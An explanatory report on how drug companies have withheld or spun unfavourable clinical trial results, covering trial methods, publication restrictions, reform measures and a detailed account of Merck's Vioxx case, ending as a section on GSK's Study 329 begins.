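# Pharmaceutical sponsors withholding unfavourable clinical trial results

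## Who runs drug trials, who owns the results and how they can be withheld

Pharmaceutical companies pay for and run most of the clinical trials that test their own drugs. Some have withheld results that threatened sales by leaving trials unpublished, publishing them late, or reporting them in a way that hid the bad news. Doctors who relied on the published papers then prescribed drugs that worked less well, or did more harm, than they had reason to think. Lawsuits have since made internal company documents public, and researchers have compared what regulators received with what journals printed. Several governments now require companies to list their trials in public registers and post the results. A similar question has arisen about artificial intelligence, because the companies that develop AI models also test them for danger and choose what to publish.

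### How a drug trial works

A clinical trial is an experiment on people. Its sponsor is the company or institution that starts it, pays for it and is legally responsible for it. Before the first patient joins, the sponsor writes a protocol, a plan that specifies who will receive which treatment, what doctors will measure and how statisticians will analyse the data.

To test a new antidepressant, a sponsor might recruit 300 people with depression and have a computer assign each of them at random to the drug or to a placebo, a pill that looks the same but has no active ingredient. Random assignment tends to balance the two groups on the traits that doctors know to matter and on those nobody has thought of, according to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline on how to report trials (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025). If neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking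 which pill, their hopes cannot bias the measurements. Any difference between the groups at the end should then come from the drug or from chance.

The protocol also names a primary outcome, the one measure by which the sponsor agrees in advance to judge the trial. One model definition from Hopewell and colleagues is the proportion of patients whose total score on a standard depression scale has fallen by at least half eight weeks after randomisation. "Depression" alone would be far too vague. Changing the scale, the threshold or the week creates a different outcome, which may give a different result. Most trials also have several secondary outcomes, which carry less weight.

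Statisticians calculate a p-value to judge whether chance alone could explain a difference. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) defines it informally as the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. In a drug trial, the model usually assumes that the drug has no effect. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is 0.05 or less, so a drug with no effect will still produce a "significant" difference in about one test in twenty. If a trial of such a drug measures ten independent outcomes, the probability that at least one is significant is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A reader who sees only that outcome cannot tell luck from a real effect. The statement also warns that a p-value above 0.05 does not show that a drug has no effect. A small trial can easily miss a real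 one.

That warning matters a great deal for side effects. Doctors in a trial record adverse events, which are medical problems that arise during the study or soon after it and that the treatment "may or may not" have caused, according to the *Glossary of Common Site Terms* of ClinicalTrials.gov, the main US trial register. The sponsor then tabulates them, with one column for each group and one row for each kind of event, and readers compare the columns. But somebody has to decide which row each event belongs in, and papers often omit details of such judgements. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 184 drug trials from four leading journals, in which 89% of the reports did not identify who decided whether the drug had caused a harm. The numbers are also small. If a drug causes one extra heart attack per thousand patients, a trial of 3,000 people, half of them on the drug, will on average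 turn up one or two extra cases, too few to distinguish from chance.

Drugs go through trials in phases. According to *Step 3*, a public guide by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), phase 1 tests doses on 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers. Phase 2 includes up to several hundred patients, still too few to show a benefit. Phase 3 includes 300 to 3,000 patients and lasts one to four years. The sponsor uses it to try to prove that the drug works, and it supplies most of the safety data. Phase 4 follows approval. Only 25 to 30% of drugs get past phase 3, so disappointing results are common. Hopewell and colleagues cite a median cost of $21.4 million for a company's phase 3 trial.

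### Who held the data around 2000

By 2000 the company sponsoring a typical industry trial designed it, held the data and decided whether anyone would publish the results. University doctors had once played a larger part, but companies had found that private contract research organisations would do the work for less money and with less trouble. Those firms received 60% of the industry's research grants in the United States in 2000, according to *Sponsorship, Authorship, and Accountability*, a statement that the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) first issued in September 2001 and now hosts under a 2007 date. The editors described investigators who had little or no say in the design and no access to the raw data, and who accepted such terms because the sponsor would otherwise find someone else. They wrote that even when an investigator had real influence, unfavourable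 results might be "buried rather than published".

Even a doctor willing to defy the sponsor had little to publish, because large trials run at many hospitals and each investigator may see only the local patients. Robert Califf, then director of the Duke Clinical Research Institute, said in a Duke Health account of a study of trial contracts that a single site almost never enrols enough people to yield a statistically significant result.

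In *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights*, Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues (2016) examined 647 protocols for trials with industry involvement, which ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved between 2000 and 2003. Of these, 456 mentioned an agreement on publication, and in 393 of the 456 (86%) the company could veto a manuscript or at least review it. This figure does not separate vetoes from rights to read and comment, and the journal editors themselves thought 30 to 60 days of review reasonable so that a company could file patents.

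In *Are investigators' access to trial data and rights to publish restricted*, Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues (2021) looked separately at control of publication and ownership of data in 42 Danish trials from 2012 and 2013. The company could delay publication in 21 of them, and in 13 the investigators had to comply with its comments. Of the 32 trials fully sponsored by companies, the company owned the data in 19, and the documents left ownership unclear in the other 13. None of the consent forms told patients about the limits on publication. Some trials still have such terms. Under the 2026 protocol for *Safety and efficacy of intradiscal nucleus pulposus allograft versus sham*, a trial of donated disc tissue for back pain, the data are the sponsor's exclusive property and the sponsor may publish "in its sole discretion".

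In 2001 the editors responded by refusing papers from trials in which the sponsor had sole control of the data or could withhold publication. The policy could not affect trials whose results were never submitted to a journal. Editors also could not rely on what authors told them. Kasenda and colleagues found 25 papers whose authors suggested that they had been free to publish, but in 18 of those cases the protocol contained a restriction.

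The regulator had far more information than practising doctors. A sponsor must give the FDA its protocols before a trial begins, report serious side effects as they occur, and submit study reports afterwards. The agency's medical officers and statisticians review the data. Doctors had none of this and learned about a drug from journals and the company's sales material, so a failed trial could be in the agency's files while every paper they read reported success.

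### Ways of withholding a result

A sponsor that controls the data has several ways of keeping bad news from doctors, and only the crudest involves hiding a whole trial.

- Not publishing a trial. At least 4,600 patients had taken part in 16 trials of the antidepressant reboxetine, but when the German institute IQWiG came to assess the drug it could analyse data on only about 1,600. The manufacturer, Pfizer, at first refused to supply the rest, as *Reporting bias in medical research*, a review of such cases, recounts.
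- Delaying it. A company with a right to hold up a paper can go on selling for another year on the strength of older and better results.
- Switching outcomes. The antidepressant fails on the planned eight-week score, and the authors present a four-week score as if it had been the test all along.
- Choosing a favourable analysis or cut-off date. Leaving out patients who quit because the drug made them ill will flatter the drug. An intention-to-treat analysis prevents this by counting everyone in the group to which chance assigned them. Dates offer similar room: in a trial of the painkiller Vioxx, Merck stopped counting heart attacks before it stopped counting stomach bleeds.
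- Relabelling harms. In Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant Paxil in adolescents, later researchers found suicidal events under the milder heading of "mood lability", according to Zarin and Tse (2016), in *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)*.
- Publishing a conclusion that the data do not support. The tables show no difference on the primary outcome, yet in the abstract, which is all that many doctors read, the authors call the drug effective.

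A careful reader can spot an unsupported conclusion from the paper alone, but needs the original patient records to spot relabelled harms. If a trial is unpublished, readers have no paper to check.

Together, these practices would make the literature favour the sponsor's product, and it does. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 75 methodological studies in which industry-funded research reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often as other research. That ratio doesn't establish the cause, because companies may also fund drugs that are more likely to work, or test them against weak competitors.

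### Unpublished does not mean suppressed

Many trials go unpublished for more mundane reasons. In *Why Are Medical and Health-Related Studies Not Being Published?*, Song, Loke and Hooper (2014) gathered 54 surveys that had asked researchers why they left studies unpublished. In the median survey, the researchers had never submitted 85% of the unpublished studies to any journal. The most common reason was lack of time or low priority (a median of 33%). Unimportant or negative results accounted for 12%, fear of rejection for 12%, and actual rejection for only 6%. Journals are partly to blame, as researchers often say, but this seems to be largely because researchers expect dull findings to be rejected and never write the paper.

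Problems with sponsors or funders came to a median of 9% (range 5% to 24%), and only four surveys had data on them. All these figures are self-reported, and half of the surveys dealt with conference abstracts. The surveys are weak evidence about large company trials, where the investigator may never learn why the sponsor dropped a paper.

Academics also leave drug trials unreported. *Barriers towards the publication of academic drug trials* covers 20 unpublished Danish trials, whose investigators mostly cited unfinished analysis, an unfinished manuscript or lack of time. Kasenda and colleagues followed a sample of trials up to 2013, about a decade after approval. Journals had published 60% of the company-sponsored trials and 60% of those that investigators sponsored with some company support. Other researchers have found that industry trials are less likely to be published, so the equal rates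 may not hold elsewhere. They do show that the lack of a published paper is, by itself, poor evidence of a company's motives.

A company may refuse to share trial data even when the data contain nothing damaging. When IQWiG assessed reboxetine, it also asked Essex Pharma for its full study reports on another antidepressant, mirtazapine, and did not get them. After bad publicity, Essex Pharma and reboxetine's manufacturer both supplied more data. This changed IQWiG's conclusion on reboxetine but not on mirtazapine, according to *Reporting bias in medical research*.

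Statistics across many trials can establish that unfavourable results go unreported more often than favourable ones, but they cannot identify who was responsible or why. Proving suppression requires further evidence, ideally internal documents in which people decide to withhold a result because of what it shows.

### Four remedies

Whatever the motive, the doctor lacks the same information. Reformers have proposed four remedies, which people often run together under the word "transparency".

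Registration means entering a trial and its planned outcomes in a public register before the first participant enrols. The ICMJE adopted it as a condition of publication in September 2004. Registration lets outsiders count the trials of a drug, see which were never published in a journal, and compare the outcomes in a paper with those in the plan, but it does not alone disclose a trial's results.

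The FDA (2026) reported that 29.6% of the studies very likely to fall under US reporting rules had no results on ClinicalTrials.gov. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable findings. However, some of the trials for which the agency sent reminders were publicly funded, and the figure does not measure how many of the missing results were unfavourable.

Results reporting requires the sponsor to post summary results on the trial register by a deadline, whatever they show. The World Health Organization asks for this within 12 months of a study's completion. Zarin and Tse, who worked on ClinicalTrials.gov, stress that the entry has to cover every planned outcome and every serious adverse event, in a fixed format that doesn't let the sponsor add a flattering conclusion. The entry still gives only totals, which the sponsor calculates using its own categories,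 so a suicide attempt recorded in the wrong category will make the totals wrong.

A regulator can also publish its file on a drug, releasing its reviewers' assessments or the full study reports that the company submitted. The assessments give readers an analysis by people who had the data and were not selling the drug. The file covers only trials that the company submitted, so it may leave out studies the company ran later for marketing.

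The fourth remedy is to share patient-level data, the separate record of each participant's treatment, test results and adverse events, so that other researchers can redo the analysis. How much they can check depends on which version of the data they receive. Researchers found the relabelled events in Study 329 because they obtained the original case report forms, on which doctors had recorded what happened. Zarin and Tse note that most proposals would release only the coded dataset, which would already contain any wrong labels. Many would also release data only after a journal had published the trial, which would exclude unpublished trials. *Breaking the silence of sharing data in medical research* records that the ICMJE has required authors to include a data-sharing statement since July 2018. Authors can comply without sharing anything, however, and Hopewell and colleagues find that data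 from most randomised trials are not shared.

Zarin and Tse describe registration, results reporting and patient-level data as a pyramid with registration at the base. Without a register, someone with every patient record from one trial could check that trial thoroughly and still not know that the sponsor had run three others.

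## Vioxx: what Merck's documents and data show

Merck launched the painkiller Vioxx in May 1999 and withdrew it on 30 September 2004. Thousands of patients sued, saying that the drug had given them heart attacks or strokes, and their lawyers obtained the company's internal memos, slides and data files. Outsiders could then compare what Merck's staff knew with what the company told the FDA and what doctors read in journals.

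Merck developed Vioxx (rofecoxib) to relieve pain without the stomach ulcers and bleeding that older anti-inflammatory painkillers such as naproxen can cause. Those drugs block two related enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-2 relieves pain and swelling, while blocking COX-1 can harm the stomach and also makes blood less likely to clot. Rofecoxib blocks mainly COX-2. By 2003 Merck was selling $2.5 billion of it a year.

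### VIGOR and the three missing heart attacks

When the FDA approved Vioxx (rofecoxib), the label carried a warning about stomach damage. The FDA reviewers Villalba and Li recorded that Merck wanted the warning removed. Merck ran a large trial called VIGOR (Vioxx Gastrointestinal Outcomes Research) to supply the evidence. Doctors at 301 centres enrolled 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis in the first half of 1999. Half took 50 mg of Vioxx a day, twice the approved maximum for osteoarthritis, and half took naproxen; there was no placebo group. The primary outcome was a confirmed ulcer, bleed, perforation or obstruction in the upper gut.

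In November 2000, the *New England Journal of Medicine* published *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen*, by Bombardier, Laine and colleagues. As Merck had hoped, patients had fewer upper gastrointestinal events on rofecoxib, 2.1 per 100 patient-years against 4.5 on naproxen. (A hundred patients followed for one year make 100 patient-years.) The article reported heart attacks as percentages, in a few sentences under "General Safety". They occurred in 0.1% of the naproxen group and 0.4% of the rofecoxib group, a relative risk of 0.2 for naproxen compared with rofecoxib.

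A relative risk is the rate of an event in one group divided by the rate in another. For stomach problems, the paper reported rofecoxib's rate divided by naproxen's, the usual order when rofecoxib is the drug under study, but for heart attacks it reported naproxen's rate divided by rofecoxib's. Berman (2021), in *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration*, a critical history in a law journal, says a careful editor should have caught this switch. A doctor skimming the page would have read that naproxen lowered the risk, when the same numbers meant that patients on rofecoxib had more than four times as many heart attacks.

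The article also left out three heart attacks, all in patients taking rofecoxib. *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005), a notice by three of the journal's editors, gives the numbers with and without them.

| Heart attacks in VIGOR | Rofecoxib | Naproxen | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients, as submitted | 17 | 4 | 4.25 (1.39 to 17.37) |
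| All patients, with the three added | 20 | 4 | 5.00 (1.68 to 20.13) |
| Patients with no medical reason to take aspirin, as submitted | 9 | 4 | 2.25 (0.63 to 10.02) |
| The same patients, with the three added | 12 | 4 | 3.00 (0.91 to 12.78) |

The confidence interval is the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. If it excludes 1, the difference is statistically significant. Both intervals for the whole trial exclude 1 and they overlap almost entirely, so the three cases barely change the overall result. They would not have changed the ratio printed in the paper, which was the inverse, because 1 ÷ 4.25 and 1 ÷ 5 both round to 0.2.

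The three missing heart attacks mattered more for the patients in the lower half of the table. The paper had reported that 4% of participants, people with a history of heart disease or stroke who should have been taking aspirin, accounted for 38% of the heart attacks, and that the difference among everyone else was not significant. That was reassuring for patients without such a history. All three missing cases were in this lower-risk group. Adding them leaves the result just short of significance, but a threefold increase with a confidence interval starting at 0.91 is poor grounds for reassurance.

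As a rough estimate from VIGOR's own figures, for every 1,000 patients treated for a year, about eight fewer had a serious gut complication on rofecoxib than on naproxen, and about six more had a heart attack.

### The argument over the cut-off date

Merck said the three heart attacks fell after a "pre-specified cut-off date", according to a 2006 news report in CMAJ, the Canadian medical journal. The fullest defence came from Thomas Schnitzer of Northwestern University, a co-author who did not work for Merck, in Pharmaceutical Executive's *Thought Leader* (2006). The trial had a data and safety monitoring board, made up of independent experts who review results while a trial is running. According to Schnitzer, the board decided during the trial to examine heart problems and chose a date to stop collecting data on them. He said the cut-off for stomach problems was "two weeks or so" later.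 He argued that changing the rules afterwards would break a basic principle of clinical research.

Setting a cut-off date in advance is a good principle, since researchers who choose the date after seeing the data can pick one that suits them. But on this account the board set the date with the trial already under way, and Bombardier and colleagues had written that the study design specified no separate analysis of heart problems. The gap also looks longer than Schnitzer remembered. In the editors' table, each group of roughly 4,000 people gains about 380 patient-years, which would take at least a month. Above all, authors can still add a sentence about three more heart attacks they know of, because a cut-off date only determines which events go into the main analysis.

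The editors had seen a Merck memorandum of 5 July 2000, which lawyers obtained by subpoena. It showed that at least two of the authors knew about the extra cases at least two weeks before submitting the first of two revisions, and four and a half months before publication. Schnitzer said that the authors outside Merck learned of these cases only six months after publication. The FDA had already posted them on its website on 8 February 2001.

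The editors' second charge was that someone had deleted data on heart problems from the manuscript two days before its first submission, in May 2000. They had discovered the deletion from a computer diskette. Schnitzer replied that the deleted table was empty. He also said that "four times the risk or five times the risk" amounts to the same thing. That is fair as statistics, but it hardly defends an article that presented a fourfold risk as a benefit of the other drug. Merck (2006) stood by the article and said that it had promptly disclosed the later events to the FDA and the medical community.

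The journal's editors had known of the three cases since 2001 but did not mention them in print until December 2005, when the litigation was well under way. They said they had believed the authors learned of the cases too late to include them. James Wright, a Canadian drug researcher who had written about the extra cases in 2002, told CMAJ that the journal should have reacted at once. Five law firms in the litigation had retained Wright as an expert. Berman adds that the journal had sold 929,000 reprints of the article, mostly to Merck, for at least $697,000.

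The FDA had the data within months, and they were on its website by early 2001, but practising doctors mostly had the reprint. Merck's sales representatives also showed them a "Cardiovascular Card" that omitted VIGOR and made Vioxx look 8 to 11 times safer than other anti-inflammatory drugs. The FDA did not change the label to include the heart findings until April 2002.

### Did naproxen protect the heart?

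Merck's explanation for the VIGOR results was that naproxen may have prevented heart attacks, since it makes blood clot less easily, somewhat as aspirin does. The Vioxx group would then have had a normal number of heart attacks and the naproxen group unusually few. VIGOR had no placebo group, so its results could not show whether naproxen had prevented heart attacks or Vioxx had caused them. The cardiologist Steven Nissen raised this question when an FDA advisory committee discussed the trial in February 2001, and he thought the data pointed at least partly to protection by naproxen.

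The theory that naproxen protected the heart was not unreasonable, but to produce a relative risk of 5 on its own, naproxen would have to prevent four out of every five heart attacks. Shari Targum, who reviewed the heart data for the FDA, noted that no placebo-controlled trial of naproxen supported such an effect. Targum also observed that the results favoured naproxen whatever the mechanism. A doctor choosing between the two drugs therefore did not need to know which one caused the difference.

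Researchers later tested the theory against the medical records of people who had taken naproxen. A Swiss group pooled 11 such studies in 2004 and found 14% fewer heart attacks among naproxen users (relative risk 0.86, interval 0.75 to 0.99), with Merck-funded studies showing more protection than the rest. If Vioxx had no effect on heart attacks, a 14% reduction from naproxen would make the risk on Vioxx about 1.2 times the risk on naproxen, which leaves most of VIGOR's fivefold difference unexplained.

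The same group also pooled randomised trials, and the results gave Merck's theory a little more support. The relative risk of a heart attack on rofecoxib was 2.93 against naproxen but only 1.04 against placebo. However, the placebo trials had so few heart attacks that the confidence interval ran from 0.34 to 3.12, and the difference between comparators could easily have been due to chance. So an honest scientist could have believed the naproxen theory in 2001. Testing it required large, long trials of rofecoxib against placebo, and Merck was already running some.

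### Deaths in the Alzheimer's trials

Merck hoped that rofecoxib might slow or prevent Alzheimer's disease, and it tested a daily dose of 25 mg against placebo in three trials. Protocol 091 included 692 patients with probable or possible Alzheimer's, and protocol 078 included 1,457 older people with mild memory problems. Merck never published the details of the third trial, protocol 126, which it stopped in March 2001 after protocol 091 had shown no benefit. In *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease*, Psaty and Kronmal (2008) reconstructed what happened to the data on deaths, using only documents that were already public. Kronmal had been a paid expert for patients suing Merck, but Psaty had taken no part in the lawsuits.

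On 8 April 2001 a Merck statistician summarised the deaths so far in an internal memo. Across the two trials, 34 of 1,069 people assigned to rofecoxib had died, against 12 of 1,078 assigned to placebo. The hazard ratio, which compares how fast deaths occur in two groups, was 2.99, with a confidence interval of 1.55 to 5.77. It was 4.43 in protocol 091 and 2.55 in protocol 078, both statistically significant.

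In a July 2001 safety update, Merck gave the FDA different totals, 29 deaths against 17, and stated that a review of the deaths did not identify a specific increased risk.

| Deaths (rofecoxib / placebo) | Protocol 091 | Protocol 078 |
|---|---|---|
| Merck's internal analysis, April 2001 | 13 / 3 | 21 / 9 |
| Merck's report to the FDA, July 2001 | 14 / 8 | 15 / 9 |
| Journal articles, 2004 and 2005: on treatment or within 14 days | 9 / 2 | 24 / 15 |
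| Journal articles: later deaths | not given | 17 / 5 |

The internal memo used an intention-to-treat analysis, so it included patients who had stopped taking the tablets. For protocol 078, the FDA received an on-treatment analysis, which counts only deaths that occur while patients are taking the tablets or within 14 days of stopping. If a man on rofecoxib developed high blood pressure, stopped taking the drug and died of a heart attack five weeks later, only the intention-to-treat analysis would count his death. The on-treatment analysis of protocol 078 left out six deaths in the rofecoxib group and none in the placebo group.

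In protocol 091, the gap in deaths between rofecoxib and placebo narrowed because the submission counted deaths for three months after the trial ended, which added five to the placebo group and one to the rofecoxib group. Psaty and Kronmal describe the submission as an on-treatment analysis overall, but their table shows this longer count. Using different counting rules for the two trials made the excess deaths on rofecoxib look smaller in both.

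An on-treatment analysis can be reasonable if a drug does harm only while it is in the body, because counting deaths long after people stop taking it adds noise and can hide a real effect. Some of the later deaths in protocol 078 do look hard to blame on the drug, because they occurred more than 48 weeks after the patient had stopped treatment. There were 12 such deaths, 11 of them in the rofecoxib group. But the method fails when the harm persists after treatment ends, or when the drug itself makes vulnerable people stop taking it. The protocol in these trials already called for analysis by intention to treat. Psaty and Kronmal recommend collecting and analysing all safety data this way, even where the protocol calls for an on-treatment analysis.

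For a meeting on 6 November 2001, Merck staff circulated slides that combined all three trials. The relative risk of death was similar by both methods, at 2.56 by intention to treat (p = 0.001) and 2.43 on treatment (p = 0.015). A month later the FDA wrote to ask whether the safety monitoring board and the ethics committees overseeing protocol 078 knew about the excess deaths in protocol 091, and whether it was ethical to continue. Merck replied that the figures were "small numeric differences" and most consistent with chance. It had not given them to the ethics committees because it did not believe there was a safety issue. Protocol 078 had no monitoring board.

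This exchange is the most damaging part of the case because the comparison was with placebo, so naproxen could not explain the excess, and Merck's own analysis by either method made chance an unlikely explanation. The FDA had spotted the excess in protocol 091 from the figures it did have. It received the full intention-to-treat data in 2003, without detailed analysis or comment.

Protocol 078 continued for about two more years, and participants signed new consent forms in 2002 to allow the extension. In that time 20 more people died in the rofecoxib group and 12 in the placebo group. Kronmal's analysis of the complete data from both trials found 57 deaths on rofecoxib and 29 on placebo, a hazard ratio of 2.13 (1.36 to 3.33). Heart disease accounted for 21 of the deaths on rofecoxib and 6 on placebo, while cancer deaths were almost equal.

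Doctors could eventually have worked out some of this from the journals. The deaths reported in the 2005 article on protocol 078 add up to 41 on rofecoxib and 20 on placebo, but Merck had already withdrawn the drug by the time the article appeared. Neither of the two articles included a statistical test of the deaths, and both called the drug "generally well tolerated". The law requiring American sponsors to post trial results on a public register was not passed until 2007.

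### When could anyone have known?

Several groups have since used cumulative analysis to find out when the risk to the heart became detectable. They added trials to the pool in the order their results became available and recalculated the risk each time. The Swiss researchers found that by the end of 2000 the relative risk of a heart attack on rofecoxib, against all comparators, was 2.30 (1.22 to 4.33). They concluded that Merck should have withdrawn the drug several years earlier. But nearly half of the heart attacks in that pool came from VIGOR, so the result would not have persuaded someone who believed the naproxen theory.

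Joseph Ross and colleagues avoided that objection by using only placebo-controlled trials. They analysed patient-level data from 30 trials, which became available through the lawsuits, and counted deaths from any cause together with heart attacks, strokes and other clotting events. By December 2000 the rate on rofecoxib was about double that on placebo, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). By June 2001 the rate was 35% higher on rofecoxib, which was borderline significant, and by April 2002 it was 39% higher (p = 0.02). A Merck spokesman told MDedge, a medical news site, that the methods were flawed and the conclusions wrong. Ross and all his co-authors were or had been consultants to people suing the company.

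Repeatedly testing the data as they accumulate also raises the chance of a false positive, so the exact month in which p reached 0.05 deserves little weight. But the estimate stayed above 1 throughout, and the last one before the withdrawal was 1.43 (1.16 to 1.76).

A recent study suggests that a regulator could have found the cardiovascular signal without Merck's trials. Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, searched the records of British general practitioners for people who had taken rofecoxib and then had a first heart attack, stroke or diagnosis of heart failure. When they compared each patient's use of the drug just before the event with the same patient's use in earlier months, an association appeared by about May 2001, within two years of the British launch. When they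 compared these patients with similar people who had not fallen ill, it took three years to appear. The overall estimated increase in risk was 83% by the first method and only 18% by the second, so such estimates can depend heavily on study design.

The researchers arrived at these dates with hindsight, already knowing which drug and which side effect to look for. Still, three quite different sets of data gave dates between late 2000 and early 2002. Throughout that period, Merck had access to data from all of its own trials that outside doctors lacked.

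### APPROVe and the withdrawal

Merck's APPROVe trial, which led to the drug's withdrawal, tested whether three years on 25 mg of rofecoxib would stop growths called polyps from returning in the bowel. It compared the drug with placebo in 2,586 people and, unlike protocol 078, had an external safety monitoring board. In September 2004, that board and the trial's steering committee recommended stopping the trial about two months early. Merck announced the worldwide withdrawal on 30 September.

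Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues (2005) reported in *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* that 46 patients on rofecoxib had confirmed clotting events, such as heart attacks and strokes, compared with 26 on placebo. The relative risk was 1.92 (1.19 to 3.11). Ten people died in each group. The naproxen theory could not explain a near doubling of risk compared with placebo.

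The paper also said that the extra risk "became apparent after 18 months", which could reassure the many people who had taken Vioxx for less time. This claim came from an analysis that had not been planned in advance. In 2006 the journal published a correction acknowledging a misstatement about the statistical test, and the journal's consultant wrote that the data could not show a shorter course to be safe, according to NEJM Clinician (2006). A separate placebo-controlled trial in people with bowel cancer found more heart and clotting problems on Vioxx after a median of 7.4 months of treatment.

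APPROVe again counted only events that occurred during treatment or within 14 days of stopping it. This was risky because 32% of the rofecoxib group stopped taking the tablets early, compared with 25% of the placebo group. Twenty-five people stopped rofecoxib because of hypertension, compared with seven who stopped the placebo. Patients whose risk of a heart attack the drug had raised were among those most likely to leave the count.

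### Who wrote the papers

The lawsuits also exposed how Merck produced its articles. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Merck Manipulated the Science about the Drug Vioxx* (2017) cites company documents showing that 16 of 20 papers on Vioxx trials had a Merck employee as lead author in the first draft and an outside academic in the published version. One draft had "External author?" in place of the lead author's name.

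Readers took the first name on a paper as a sign that somebody independent had checked the data. Jeffrey Lisse was lead author of the report on ADVANTAGE, a 12-week Merck trial comparing Vioxx with naproxen. The report omitted some of the deaths. In an interview quoted in *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, an article on ghostwriting, Lisse said that Merck had designed, paid for and run the trial and had written the first version of the paper. It is not improper for the people who ran a trial to write it up, and academics can contribute a good deal after a first draft. But when asked about one disputed death, Lisse answered, "Basically, I went with the cardiovascular data that was presented to me."

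### How many people did Vioxx harm?

The number of people harmed by Vioxx can only be estimated, because a heart attack caused by the drug looks like any other. Researchers multiply the excess risk found in studies by the number of people who took the drug. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* cites an estimate by David Graham, an FDA drug safety official, and colleagues of up to 120,000 heart and circulatory events in the United States, 40,000 to 60,000 of them fatal. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* puts the American toll at about 100,000 heart attacks and 10,000 deaths. The two estimates are fairly close on the number of events but differ by a factor of at least four on deaths, largely because they are based on different shares of fatal cases.

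Moslemzadeh and colleagues mention a possible 1.3 million extra events worldwide. They apply the figure from APPROVe, 16 extra events per 1,000 patients, to all 80 million people who ever used Vioxx. But participants in APPROVe took the drug for well over two years on average, while many ordinary users would have taken it for a few weeks, so 1.3 million is probably much too high. Even the lower American estimates, though, would make Vioxx one of the most harmful drugs of its time.

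### The settlements and the Martin report

By September 2006 Merck faced more than 14,200 lawsuits and had won four trials and lost four, according to Insurance Journal's *Merck Audit Claims Vioxx Execs Acted Responsibly* (2006). In November 2007 it agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the American injury claims, without admitting fault. The settlement spared both sides thousands more trials and meant that juries would never rule on most of the claims.

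In 2011 Merck agreed to plead guilty to one misdemeanour, misbranding, and to pay $950 million to the federal government and the states. This comprised a fine of about $322 million and a civil settlement of $628 million. The charge was that Merck had promoted Vioxx for rheumatoid arthritis before the FDA approved that use, according to the Justice Department's case page, *US v. Merck Sharp & Dohme Corporation*. Merck was not charged with hiding heart attacks. Claims about what its representatives had told doctors about Vioxx's effects on the heart were part of the separate civil settlement, according to NEJM's *Merck Pleads Guilty and Pays $950 Million for Illegal Promotion of Vioxx* (2011).

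Merck's managers have one substantial document in their favour. After the withdrawal, a committee of six outside directors hired John Martin, a former federal judge at the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, to investigate. The investigation took 20 months, cost Merck $21 million and produced a report of more than 1,700 pages, including appendices. Martin criticised "poor judgment and errors", including public statements that played down the dangers, according to FDAnews' *Vioxx Report Clears Merck of Ignoring Risks, but Slams "Poor Judgment"*. But he found no basis for the claim that senior officials had knowingly endangered patients to protect profits. He concluded that no senior scientist at Merck believed before the APPROVe trial that Vioxx caused clots, according to a passage quoted by Pharma Marketing Network, a trade blog. Several executives said that they or their families had taken the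 drug until the day of the withdrawal.

Critics pointed out that Merck had paid for the report. One securities lawyer told the Los Angeles Times, in *Merck-Funded Study Backs It on Vioxx Issue*, that no one could be surprised by the conclusion of Merck's own counsel. Nobody had directly asked Martin's team about conflicts of interest with Merck, though a partner said that professional ethics would have obliged them to disclose any. According to Claims Journal (2006), Martin cited the report's size as evidence of independence, but this is a weak argument.

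The evidence about family members carries some weight, because people do not usually give their relatives a drug that they think causes heart attacks. It is quite possible that Merck's scientists had talked themselves into the naproxen theory and sincerely believed it. But even if the company believed that Vioxx was safe, it could still have owed the FDA, the ethics committees and the patients in protocol 078 an analysis showing a threefold death rate. Berman, who has read the internal emails, argues however that Merck's scientists knew of the risk while the company promoted the drug. The published evidence supports the claim that Merck withheld important results much more strongly than the claim that its senior scientists privately thought the drug was killing people.

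### What documents from lawsuits can establish

Without the lawsuits, outsiders could have seen that the FDA's postings differed from the journal articles, but a sceptic could have attributed the differences to confusion or an innocent choice of method. The lawsuits made the April 2001 memo public. It is evidence of what the company knew, because its date shows that Merck had one analysis three months before the FDA received a different one.

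Merck's intent is harder to establish. A memo records what one person wrote, and colleagues may have disagreed with it or never read it. Outsiders also see only a selection of the documents. Lawyers for the patients looked for the worst ones, and many others stayed confidential, including some that Kronmal had reviewed but the 2008 article could not use. Most of the people who know the files well have worked for one side or the other. Still, the two sides agree on a good deal. Schnitzer did not deny the three heart attacks or that Merck staff knew of them, and Merck's own statistician produced the hazard ratio of 2.99. The two sides disagree about what the company should have done with those numbers.

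The Vioxx case doesn't show how often other companies behave the same way. It went to court because millions of people had taken the drug and heart attacks lead to large damages claims. If a sponsor hides a trial in which its drug failed to work, patients stay ill but have no injury to sue over, so the sponsor's internal documents stay private. A company that reported every result honestly would also be unlikely to face 14,200 lawsuits and have its memos read out in court. To estimate how common the practice is, researchers need a complete list of trials for many drugs, including drugs that never led to a lawsuit.

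## Study 329: what the company's papers on Paxil in adolescents show

Study 329 is a rare case in which a company's internal papers on a drug that did not work have become public. SmithKline Beecham, which became part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) in 2000, sponsored this trial of its antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil in North America, Seroxat in Britain) in depressed teenagers. The drug failed on both primary outcomes, but a journal article then called it effective. Families whose children had killed themselves or tried to while taking Paxil later sued GSK, and their lawyers spent months going through hundreds of boxes of company documents. One of those lawyers, Murgatroyd (2025), later sued the journal himself and quotes many of the documents in his *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*. The complaint gives only one side's case, but it draws heavily on letters, memos and sworn testimony.

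### The trial and its planned outcomes

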